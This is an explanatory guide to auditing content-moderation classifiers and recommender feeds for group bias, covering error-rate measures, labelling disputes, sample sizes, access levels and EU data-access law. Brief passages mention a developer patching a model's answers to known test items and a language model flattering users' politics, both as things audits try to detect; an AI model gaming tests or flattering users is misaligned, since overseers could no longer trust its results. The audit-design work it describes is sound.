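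Errors about women persisted in another model, Hy4 Preview, which missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It classified contempt for "women like you" as personal dislike, but contempt for "trans people like you" as hate speech. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless items) above 95%, so reporting only that overall figure would have hidden this gap.

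The first gap is still real, because people do use reclaimed slurs, and a model that flags them will silence some communities more than others. The swap test checks only whether the identity term itself changes the decision. It also works only where the sentence means the same thing after the swap, which rules out most slurs and stereotypes.

### Exposure compared with what?

A recommender usually makes no yes-or-no decision that an auditor can mark as correct. The usual measure is therefore how much a group is seen, relative to some baseline:

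exposure ratio = group's share of what users were shown ÷ group's share of the baseline

Suppose women's posts receive 27% of all views on a platform. The other figures in this example are invented too.

| Baseline | Women's share of it | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that post | 40% | 0.68 |
| Posts | 30% | 0.90 |
| Views in a chronological feed | 25% | 1.08 |

A campaigner could report that women get a third less exposure than they should, and the platform could report that its algorithm favours women, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

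The baseline has to match the complaint. If women say that their posts don't get the same chance as men's, women's share of posts is a sensible baseline. Their share of accounts also reflects differences in how often men and women post, which the ranking may not have caused. Comparing against a chronological feed, as Twitter's researchers did in their amplification study, isolates the effect of ranking but assumes that existing follower counts are fair. That assumption favors the platform if its own suggestions of whom to follow helped produce those counts.

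Predicted engagement is a poor baseline because a system that ranks by it will look almost perfectly fair, whatever the ranking does to any group.

For ads, the natural baseline is the users the advertiser targeted who were online to see the ad. The measure in Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads also compares the people who saw an ad with those eligible to see it.

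Auditors should also say how they count a view. A post at the top of a feed gets more attention than one 40 places down, so some measures give more weight to higher positions.

### Who decides what the correct label is

Every false positive is a disagreement between a classifier and a label. The label can come from the platform's written policy, hired annotators, or members of the group concerned.

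If the auditor labels posts by the platform's policy, the audit measures whether the platform applies its own rules evenly, not whether the rules are fair. Small details of a policy can have large effects. When Wang and Song gave the models a written definition of hate speech that didn't list immigrants, Hy4's excess false negative rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 passed 13 statements it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list. An audit that took its labels from that definition could arguably count this change as an improvement.

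Hired annotators often disagree. Researchers measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites earlier studies that found an alpha of 0.5 for toxic Wikipedia comments and 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech.

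In HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal, 42.6% of the disagreement between annotators concerned the line between hateful and offensive, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). If a platform bans hateful posts but allows offensive ones, which posts it removes depends on where that line is drawn. Models were also 22 points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones, though accuracy means little where the annotators couldn't agree on a label.

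Some apparent errors are errors in the labels. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, two of the researchers reread a sample of the services' apparent errors. They thought 13% of Perspective API's apparent false positives, and 10% of OpenAI's, were hateful. For the other three services the figure was 2% or 3%. They were unsure about another 9% to 17%, depending on the service.

Having members of the group rate the comments changes the labels. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different ratings from other raters. They tended to find comments more toxic, so using their labels could turn some apparent false positives into correct flags. One might expect the opposite for reclaimed slurs, with group members rating them as less toxic than other raters do.

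Group members also disagree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing slurs used against their own group, with 100 posts per slur. Agreement on whether a moderation system should report a post as hate speech never exceeded an alpha of 0.25. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, but it is enough to show that a community may not have a single view.

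The answers also depended on who the annotators imagined had written the post. For the n-word, the average difference between Perspective API's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 if they assumed the author wasn't Black. It rose to 0.42 for the same posts and scores if they assumed the author was Black.

Even with a panel from the right group, someone must decide how many votes make a post harmful. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) does not settle this question. The choice can reverse a finding. Suppose a group's sample has 850 posts that the panel unanimously considers permitted, 50 that it unanimously considers violating, and 100 on which it disagrees. The classifier flags 17 of the permitted posts, 45 of the violating posts and 60 of the disputed posts.

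| Disputed posts count as | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 77 of 950 (8.1%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Violating | 17 of 850 (2%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |

The first row suggests over-moderation and the second under-moderation. If a comparison group has few disputed posts, its rates will hardly change however the auditor treats them, so the disparity will depend almost entirely on how the auditor treats the other group's disputed posts. An honest auditor would publish both versions.

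### Working out who belongs to which group

Platforms seldom record race or religion, and data protection law restricts collecting them. Self-reported data is the best source where it exists, but the people who answer may be unrepresentative of users as a whole, especially when only a small minority answer, as at LinkedIn.

In the US, the standard substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed and financial regulators have used to check lenders for discrimination. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone with a given surname, from census data, and updates it using the person's address:

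P(race, given surname and area) = P(race, given surname) × P(area, given race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose 60% of people with a user's surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the user's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the probability that the user is Black is 1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 73%.

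The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. It works better for identifying Hispanic and Asian Americans, whose surnames are often distinctive, than for telling Black from white Americans. It also needs a real surname and an address, which outside auditors rarely have and many social media accounts don't show.

Outside auditors more often rely on the text of posts to identify groups. One widely used dialect model learned to recognize African American English from tweets matched to the racial make-up of the areas they came from. Many Black users write in standard English most of the time, so a dialect audit measures how a platform treats a way of writing rather than a racial group.

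Language is usually easier to detect. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited a TikTok video classifier by language and could not identify the language of 74 of the 790 clips. They kept these clips as a separate group because dropping them could have hidden a disparity. They did not infer users' demographics, because doing so would have added a second source of doubt to their results.

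Identity terms show who a post is about. Searching for them with a word list is quick but misses phrases such as "same-sex marriage", so Borkan and colleagues had people mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 comments.

### How wrong group labels change the gap

Suppose the true false positive rate is 10% for group A and 5% for group B. The auditor's labels are imperfect: 80% of the posts labelled A really come from A, and 90% of those labelled B really come from B. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with moderation, the auditor will measure:

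- 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9% for group A
- 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5% for group B

Labeling errors make the five-point gap appear as 3.5 points. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap times (a + b − 1), where a and b are the shares of correct labels in each group. An auditor who can estimate a and b, for example from a smaller sample of people who stated their race, can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by (a + b − 1), which here gives 3.5 / 0.7 = 5 points. This correction increases the margin of error by the same factor, so an audit with less accurate labels needs a larger sample to reach the same precision.

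Auditors can also overestimate the gap when the labelling errors are related to moderation. Suppose that half of Black users' permitted posts are in African American English, that nobody else writes in it, and that the platform wrongly flags 10% of those posts and 5% of all other permitted posts. An auditor who used dialect as a stand-in for race would report a gap of five points. The true gap between Black users and everyone else is 2.5 points, because the platform wrongly flags 7.5% of Black users' permitted posts and 5% of everyone else's.

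Cut-offs cause a similar problem. If the auditor counts someone as Black only when BISG gives a probability above 80%, the sample will consist mostly of people in segregated neighbourhoods. The platform may treat their posts differently from those of Black users elsewhere. Weighting each post by the probabilities keeps everyone in the sample but causes the shrinkage described above.

### How many posts are enough

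With false positive rates p₁ and p₂ measured on n₁ and n₂ permitted posts, the approximate 95% interval for the gap is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If an audit of 1,000 permitted posts per group finds false-positive rates of 10% and 5%, the gap is 5 points, with a standard error of 1.17 points and a 95% interval from about 2.7 to 7.3. With 100 posts per group, the same rates give an interval from about −2.3 to 12.3. A platform could correctly report the smaller audit as finding "no significant bias", but this would be misleading because the result is consistent with a gap of 12 points as well as with equal treatment.

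It is better to calculate the sample size before collecting data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 5% in one group and 10% in another, an auditor needs about 430 permitted posts per group. With 100 per group, the chance is only about 27%. Smaller gaps require much larger samples, and detecting a difference between 5% and 7.5% takes about 1,470 posts per group.

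Only permitted posts count towards the false positive rate. Subasi and Chudziak had 790 clips, but their smallest group included just 12 permitted ones. The false negative rate counts only violating posts, which are rare. If 1% of posts break the rules, a random sample must contain about 100,000 posts to yield 1,000 violations.

Auditors therefore often build test sets with extra violating posts. The error rates remain usable if the added posts are typical, but precision does not, because it depends on the share of posts that are violating. A classifier with a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate has a precision of 94% when half the posts are violating, 64% when a tenth are, and 14% when one in a hundred is. Some test sets can't support every measure. The public version of *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, contains only harmless examples, so it can yield only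 a false positive rate.

Posts by the same author are not independent evidence, because a classifier that misclassifies one post will probably misclassify others written in the same style. Hartmann and colleagues mention a hate speech dataset in which a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets. If 1,000 posts come from 100 people, the real margin of error can be much larger than the standard formula gives. An auditor should limit the number of posts per author or calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole authors.

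An audit can need fewer queries if it uses earlier answers to choose which texts to query next. The method in *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) trains two stand-in models that fit all the answers collected so far, one implying the largest possible AUC gap and the other the smallest. It then queries the texts on which their predictions differ most. In a test on a classifier with a planted bias, it estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries, while stratified sampling needed 5,956. With a commercial model and a different task, the reduction was smaller, from 1,748 queries to 340. The method chooses from a pool of texts that already have correct labels and group labels, so it doesn't reduce the amount of labelling.

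### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who tests enough groups will find a disparity somewhere. If a platform treats everyone equally and the auditor runs eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Comparing every pair among eight groups takes 28 tests.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real gaps. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2:

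| p-value | No correction (limit 0.05) | Bonferroni (limit 0.0125) | Holm (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Significant | Significant | Significant (0.0125) |
| 0.015 | Significant | Not significant | Significant (0.0167) |
| 0.03 | Significant | Not significant | Not significant (0.025) |
| 0.2 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

A sample of 1,000 posts per group is large enough for the five-point gap to remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for 28 tests. The interval widens from 2.7–7.3 to about 1.3–8.7 points and still excludes zero. But the correction doubles the number of posts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, from about 430 to about 865 per group.

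Every extra measure, threshold or language an auditor tries adds to the number of tests, even if the write-up leaves it out. The easiest way to guard against chance findings is to name one or two main comparisons in writing before seeing any data, and to treat any other finding as a lead to check on new posts.

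## What access each audit question requires

Once an auditor has chosen a measure, the next problem is getting the data. Access comes in levels, which run roughly from what anyone can see to what only a platform's engineers can do:

1. Public pages and reports, including visible posts, published rules and any released code.
2. Black-box queries. These include test accounts, because the auditor controls what the account does and sees what the feed shows in return.
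3. Outcome records, which list what the platform did to real posts or showed to real users, including removals and appeals.
4. Scores, thresholds and policy versions: the score each post received, the threshold in force that day and the wording of the rule.
5. Training data and internal experiments, including tests the company never published.
6. The model itself, which the auditor can run privately and look inside.
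7. Live experiments, in which the auditor changes what randomly chosen users get and measures the effect.

Outsiders can usually manage the first two levels alone, and users can donate some outcome records. The rest requires the company's consent, a legal right such as the DSA's data access rules, or a settlement like the one that gives a reviewer data on Meta's housing ads.

| Question | Lowest level that can answer it | What else the auditor needs |
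|---|---|---|
| Does the platform publish error rates for each language? | Public pages and reports | Nothing |
| Does swapping an identity term change a classifier's output? | Black-box queries | Matched sentences |
| Does the ranked feed favour one party more than the chronological feed does? | Black-box queries, through test accounts | Many varied accounts |
| Does the platform remove one group's posts more often? | Outcome records | Group labels for authors |
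| Does it wrongly remove one group's posts more often? | Outcome records, with the posts' content | Group labels and a fresh judgement on each sampled post |
| Would a different threshold shrink the gap? | Scores and thresholds | The same labels and judgements |
| Did annotators mark one dialect as hateful more often? | Training data | Dialect labels and a second opinion on the annotations |
| Did the company already know about the gap? | Internal experiments | A complete list of past tests |
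| Does the model pick up an author's dialect internally? | The model itself | Posts whose dialect is known |
| Would a new ranking rule change each group's reach? | Live experiments | Random assignment and group labels |

A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. An auditor with a full copy of a classifier can find out how it scores any sentence, but can't tell whose posts the platform removed last month.

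### A vendor's interface is not the platform

The commercial services that websites rent are the easiest moderation systems to query. But large platforms often run their own models, and even a site that rents a model applies a threshold to its output and also uses the account's history, human review and ranking.

Suppose a service scores a harmless joke at 0.82 in one dialect and 0.74 in another. A site that removes everything above 0.8 deletes only the first version, while a site that sends everything above 0.7 to competent reviewers deletes neither. The scores are equally biased at both sites, but only the first site's removals differ by dialect.

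Audits of rebuilt systems have the same limitation. Subasi and Chudziak audited their own reconstruction of a published academic classifier for TikTok clips, so their results are not evidence about the system TikTok uses.

### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits require more than submitting inputs to a system and observing its outputs. The paper covers AI systems in general, especially large language models, but much of its argument applies to moderation. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, so any test set can miss rare failures. The outputs don't reveal which component went wrong. A developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to the test items without fixing the underlying flaw.

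Full access to the model, called white-box access, lets an auditor calculate which changes to an input would most alter the output, instead of guessing, and examine how the model represents its inputs. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a language model flatters users' political views. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. Showing that the model's internal representations don't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers to their politics.

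Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. They warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it leads people to trust a system without good reason.

Subasi and Chudziak's audit supports part of this argument. The classifier's decisions alone showed no significant disparity. The largest gap in false positive rates, about 8 points, was between English clips and clips whose language the software couldn't identify. That estimate was based on 58 clips, and the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

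Earlier in the pipeline, the auditors could use all 790 clips. The classifier reads at most 64 word pieces of text per clip, and Vietnamese breaks into more pieces than English. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the median English clip. The auditors did not show that this changed any decision, but engineers could test whether it does. This part of the audit required intermediate data from the pipeline, but not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

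Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to black-box audits. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the same training data or the same code can produce many models that behave differently. Only tests of the finished model directly show how it behaves. Queries also reveal little proprietary information, can cover situations that haven't happened yet, and still work after the company rebuilds the model.

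But they agree that queries aren't always enough, for example when a court cares about a developer's intentions. They suggest that an audit of Facebook's training procedure might have made the company justify the extra weight it gave emoji reactions. Facebook introduced that weighting around 2017, but the public learned of the problems it caused only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

Outside auditors have found a lot without deeper access. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviewed 62 algorithm audits; 30 collected data directly from websites and 16 recruited ordinary users. More recently, outsiders have shown that commercial moderation services over-flag reclaimed slurs and that X's algorithmic feed changes the political mix of what people see. These audits are better at detecting disparities than at explaining them.

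Deeper access carries risks. Outcome records can expose what people wrote and later deleted. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable trade secret in a commercial AI product, and spammers would benefit from knowing a platform's thresholds. The company can also withdraw its permission from an auditor who depends on it.

Casper and colleagues think companies can control most of the security risk. A company could run auditors' tests on its own servers without letting them copy the model, or host auditors in a secure room and bind them to confidentiality, as financial firms do. These measures do less to reduce auditors' dependence on the company. Companies also have an interest in this debate. According to Casper and colleagues, Google argued while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source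 code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

Casper and colleagues are right that queries aren't enough for fairness audits of platforms, but model weights are rarely the most useful thing to request next. Complaints about wrongful removal concern real posts, and the weights contain no record of what happened to them. An auditor with limited bargaining power would usually do better to ask for records of what happened to each post, including the scores and thresholds.

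### Getting more from a limited number of queries

Even black-box access can be limited, because many services charge for queries or cap them. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), one auditor complained that Twitter was charging "astronomical" amounts for its API, the interface through which programs request data.

Active sampling, which uses earlier answers to choose the next queries, makes a small budget go further. The savings depend on how precise the answer must be. Hartmann and colleagues achieved their 41-fold reduction when they wanted to estimate the AUC gap to within 0.02. This table gives the average number of queries needed for a looser estimate, to within 0.05:

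| Test | Active sampling | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier with planted bias | 80 | 452 |
| Commercial language model judging occupations from biographies | 148 | 212 |

The planted bias was severe. Flipping the training labels of posts about marginalised groups produced an AUC gap of about 0.14, so the 41-fold saving may be close to a best case. In the biography test, active sampling did worse than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. The true gap there was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate that could be off by 0.05 might not show which group the model served better.

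The method also gives the auditor a range for the gap and stops when the range is narrow enough. The true gap fell inside the range more than 95% of the time in the hate speech test, but less often in the biography test, where the stand-in models differed more from the audited one. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the range as a guarantee when the models differ that much.

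Active sampling requires the auditor to retrain the stand-in models repeatedly on expensive hardware. It therefore makes most sense when queries are scarcer than computing power, for instance when an auditor rechecks an expensive service after every update.

### Checking that the audited system is the one users meet

A platform can change its system during an audit, or give the auditor different answers than it gives users. It may do either without meaning to deceive anyone.

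The simplest precaution is to record, for every query, the time, the exact input and output, and any version number the service reports. The auditor should also ask for a dated list of changes to models, thresholds and policies. The firms that conduct the EU's yearly audits mostly check whether controls work at a single point in time. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces this habit to financial auditing, where systems change slowly. It is poorly suited to recommenders, which change faster.

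Repeating the same test can reveal unannounced changes to a system. Suppose an auditor submits the same 200 posts twice on the first day and 2 decisions differ between the runs. If 16 decisions differ from the first day's a month later, the system has probably changed, and the auditor shouldn't pool results from before and after the change.

Neither precaution helps if the platform treats the auditor differently from the start. In that case, the auditor needs data collected some other way. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac (2026) recorded everything that two sock-puppet accounts (accounts that the auditor creates and operates) saw on TikTok and Meta's platforms during two election periods, then looked up the same posts through the interfaces that the companies offer researchers. Data was systematically missing because the companies limited which posts the interfaces covered,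 removed details and restricted how researchers could use the interfaces. Two accounts are too few to estimate how much data is missing for users in general, but they show that an auditor can't assume these interfaces are complete.

A platform's explanations need checking too. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed test accounts with "You commented on similar videos," although the accounts had never commented on anything.

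Comparing an audit interface with what users see works only if the platform doesn't also manipulate what the auditor sees as a user. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) recommends that auditors make themselves harder to identify, for example by changing IP addresses and imitating ordinary users' behaviour.

An auditor can also check whether the answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a method in which the auditor first works out what kinds of model a platform could reasonably be using for the task. Suppose good hate speech classifiers agree with a set of labels about 90% of the time, and a platform's answers show no disparity between groups but agree with the labels only 70% of the time. The platform may have altered answers to equalise the groups, or it may just have a bad classifier, so the low agreement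 is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating. Cheating is easier if the platform receives all the queries at once, which is another reason to send them in rounds.

### The dispute over Meta's election study

Even an experiment on live traffic can leave doubt about which system the researchers measured. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared randomly chosen, consenting Facebook and Instagram users who were given a chronological feed with users who kept the usual ranked feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. On Facebook, the ranked feed had a 40.9% lower share of content from untrustworthy sources.

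However, Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the November election, partly to push down untrustworthy news. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (*Science*, 2024) that the changes had altered the experiment's comparison group. Using a different Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Meta had undone the changes by March 2021.

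If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal ranked feed would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. The true correction is probably smaller, because the changes can have affected only about the last seven of the 13 weeks. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

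Meta replied that it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reported that Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Both accounts could be true. Guess and colleagues said that their results applied only to the feed Facebook was using at the time, that their paper had included this caveat, and that their overall conclusions stood.

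The argument then widened to Meta's influence over the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), both co-authors of the study, rejected a claim that such projects had let industry control how researchers coded variables, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* countered that none of the original publications from Meta's collaborations had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

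Bagchi and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the random assignment still supports conclusions about Facebook's feed that autumn. The study is weaker evidence about the feed in ordinary times, though many readers used it that way. An auditor running a similar experiment should require written notice of every ranking change, publish the dates with the results, and repeat the comparison in a quieter period.

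### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography might one day let a company prove which model it is using without revealing the model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true while hiding the information behind it. A platform could publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties it to one classifier, and prove that this classifier's false positive rates on a test set differ between groups by less than two percentage points. It could then attach proofs to later decisions to show that the same classifier made them.

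*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described such work as preliminary. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) surveys research including proofs that a company trained a decision tree fairly and certificates that cover data a model receives in use. Its own method hides the auditor's queries from the company, which makes it harder for the company to tailor its answers to the audit.

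Nobody appears to have run such a proof across a platform's whole moderation or ranking system. Decision trees are much simpler than the models platforms use, and a feed like Facebook's relies on many models. The company would need a new commitment every time it changed one of them. A proof about a classifier also doesn't cover human reviewers, and it can't show that the test set's labels are correct.

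## Obtaining platform data under EU and UK law

Outside auditors used to get much of their data from tools that platforms offered voluntarily. Twitter withdrew its free research interface for academics in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the EU's DSA now gives researchers two rights to data from very large platforms.

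| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What anyone can see on the platform | Non-public data, such as removed posts |
| Who qualifies | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Independent researchers at a research organisation |
| Where to apply | The platform | A national regulator |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, with extensions |
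| After a refusal | Report the platform to a regulator or the Commission | Seek a review under national law |

### Public data from the platform

Under Article 40(12) of the DSA, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must show that they need the data to study the "systemic risks" in the EU that Article 34 lists, and they may use it only for that purpose. The platform should provide the data in real time where technically possible.

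If a platform refuses a data request, the researcher has no quick remedy. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers can report the refusal to a national regulator or the Commission. The Commission won't give an opinion on individual cases, but it may act if it suspects a systematic breach. Platforms also disagree about which data is public, and their application procedures differ widely.

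Auditors can use public data to measure some kinds of exposure, such as how many views different groups' posts receive, but not how often a platform wrongly removes posts, because removed posts are no longer public.

### Non-public data through a regulator

Article 40(4) covers the records that complaints about wrongful removal usually depend on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out the application procedure and took effect on 29 October 2025. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on applications, so Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of them.

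Applicants must meet seven conditions:

- They belong to a research organisation.
- They are independent of commercial interests.
- They disclose who funds the project.
- They can meet the security, confidentiality and data protection requirements for the data they want.
- The data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate.
- The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them.
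- They will publish the results free of charge.

A civil society group that does scientific research can qualify as a research organisation, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, but a journalist or campaigner who isn't affiliated with a research organisation is limited to public data. Researchers must also be independent of commercial interests, and disclosing those interests isn't enough. Contracted auditors get access under Article 37 instead.

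The procedure has up to six steps:

1. The researchers apply through the Commission's online portal, with a separate application for each platform. They can send it to their own country's regulator, which gives a first opinion, or directly to the one that will decide.
2. Within 80 working days, the deciding regulator either sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the applicants why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.
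3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It can do so on only two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets.
4. The regulator decides on the changes within 15 days.
5. If the platform still objects, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which the regulator can decline. Mediation must start within 20 working days and end within another 40, and the platform pays for it. If it fails, the regulator's decision stands.
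6. The platform gives access by the date in the request.

Without an extension or a court case, steps 2 to 5 take up to 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about eight months. The law firm Matheson's briefing *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes that a platform that thinks the researchers aren't entitled to any data may have to challenge the reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law. The firm expects case law to develop quickly.

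Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions of access but don't automatically justify a refusal. The regulator sets the conditions. It might let the platform send files to the researchers, or require a secure processing environment, where researchers can analyse the data but can't take it away. The environment's operator must log what each user does and provide enough computing power for the project.

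Platforms can't restrict the use of standard analysis software or impose their own deletion rules unless the reasoned request includes those terms. They must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes to the system.

The delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request, including archives of moderated content, data on moderation systems, records of what individual users saw, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform tries out a feature on some of its users. Scores and thresholds plausibly count as data on moderation systems. The examples don't include copies of a model or permission to run new experiments on users, so an auditor can't assume they will get either.

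### A sample request for a fairness audit

Suppose a university team suspects that a platform's hate speech classifier wrongly flags more Romanian posts than German ones. Language is a convenient choice of group because nobody has to infer users' ethnicity. The core of the application might look like this:

| Part of the application | Draft |
|---|---|
| Research question | From January to March 2026, did the classifier flag a larger share of permitted posts in Romanian than in German? |
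| Systemic risk | Negative effects on non-discrimination and freedom of expression, under Article 34(1)(b). The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights names language as a ground of discrimination. |
| Sample | For each language, 1,500 randomly chosen flagged posts, 1,500 randomly chosen unflagged posts, and the total number of each. |
| Data fields | Text of the post, language label, classifier score, threshold and policy version in force, action taken, whether a person or a machine decided, any appeal and its outcome, and a random code for each author. |
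| Access | A secure processing environment. No usernames, and only aggregate results leave it. |
| Why less would not do | Public data omits removed posts, and the platform's own totals would rely on its own view of which removals were mistakes. |

The team needs a reason for each field it requests. The text lets fluent speakers judge every post again under the platform's policy. The score and threshold let the team test whether a different threshold would shrink the gap. Appeal outcomes show whether the platform corrects its mistakes equally often in both languages when people appeal. With the author codes, the team can account for several posts by the same person.

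The sample needs explaining too, because wrongly flagged posts are rare. Suppose the platform has a million Romanian posts from those three months and flagged 10,000 of them. The team finds that 30% of the sampled flagged posts and 99% of the sampled unflagged ones were permitted. Scaling up gives 3,000 wrongly flagged posts and 980,100 permitted posts that the classifier left alone:

false positive rate = 3,000 / (3,000 + 980,100) = 0.31%

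A simple random sample of 3,000 posts would contain about nine wrongly flagged posts, far too few to compare two languages. If the team asks for half the sample to come from flagged posts, it can request thousands of posts instead of hundreds of thousands, which also makes the request easier to defend as proportionate.

Auditors can use the DSA Transparency Database, where platforms log their moderation decisions in almost real time, to count removals but not to identify mistakes. Its entries don't contain the posts themselves, and it has no entries for posts that the platform left alone.

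### No approvals by September 2026

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). Most concerned social media. No researcher had obtained data, although a Commission official said the process was improving (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

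Four months later, on 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications, as Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. No approval appears to have become public since.

Two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included user-reported content and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, both of which a fairness auditor would also want. In February 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the application for failing five of the seven conditions (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

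The team's members worked full-time at universities, but they hadn't proved they were eligible because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority, Coimisiún na Meán. It accepts only English and Irish, according to its guidance page *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The team also hadn't said enough about independence from commercial interests, security, the need for the data and the period it covered, or how it would publish results without exposing personal data.

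Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had treated a legal procedure like a grant application. They recommend involving the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They also acknowledge that they applied before much of the guidance existed. Later applicants may do better, so this case is weak evidence of how strict regulators will be in the long run. Under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, a refused applicant has 14 days to ask for a review.

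Applying takes a lot of work, even for well-prepared teams. Bruns describes several rounds of questions from regulators, and requirements that include data management plans, data protection impact assessments and recognised security standards. A team comparing hate speech enforcement on four platforms would need four applications. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply if they study risks in the EU, as *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains, but Global Partners Digital (2026) found that most of the support for applicants is in Europe.

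Even successful applicants will have trouble letting others check their work. Coimisiún na Meán says that vetted researchers can't share the data with peer reviewers or use it for a second project, and that adding a team member requires a new application. Someone who doubts the Romanian result would have to apply for the same data and wait. The team could reduce the problem by publishing its analysis code, its labelling instructions and the exact wording of its request.

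### The dispute over what "data" means

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined ten submissions on the draft delegated act from companies behind 15 of the 25 designated services. Amazon and Booking.com wanted the word to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta said platforms shouldn't have to create new data, for example by building new logging tools.

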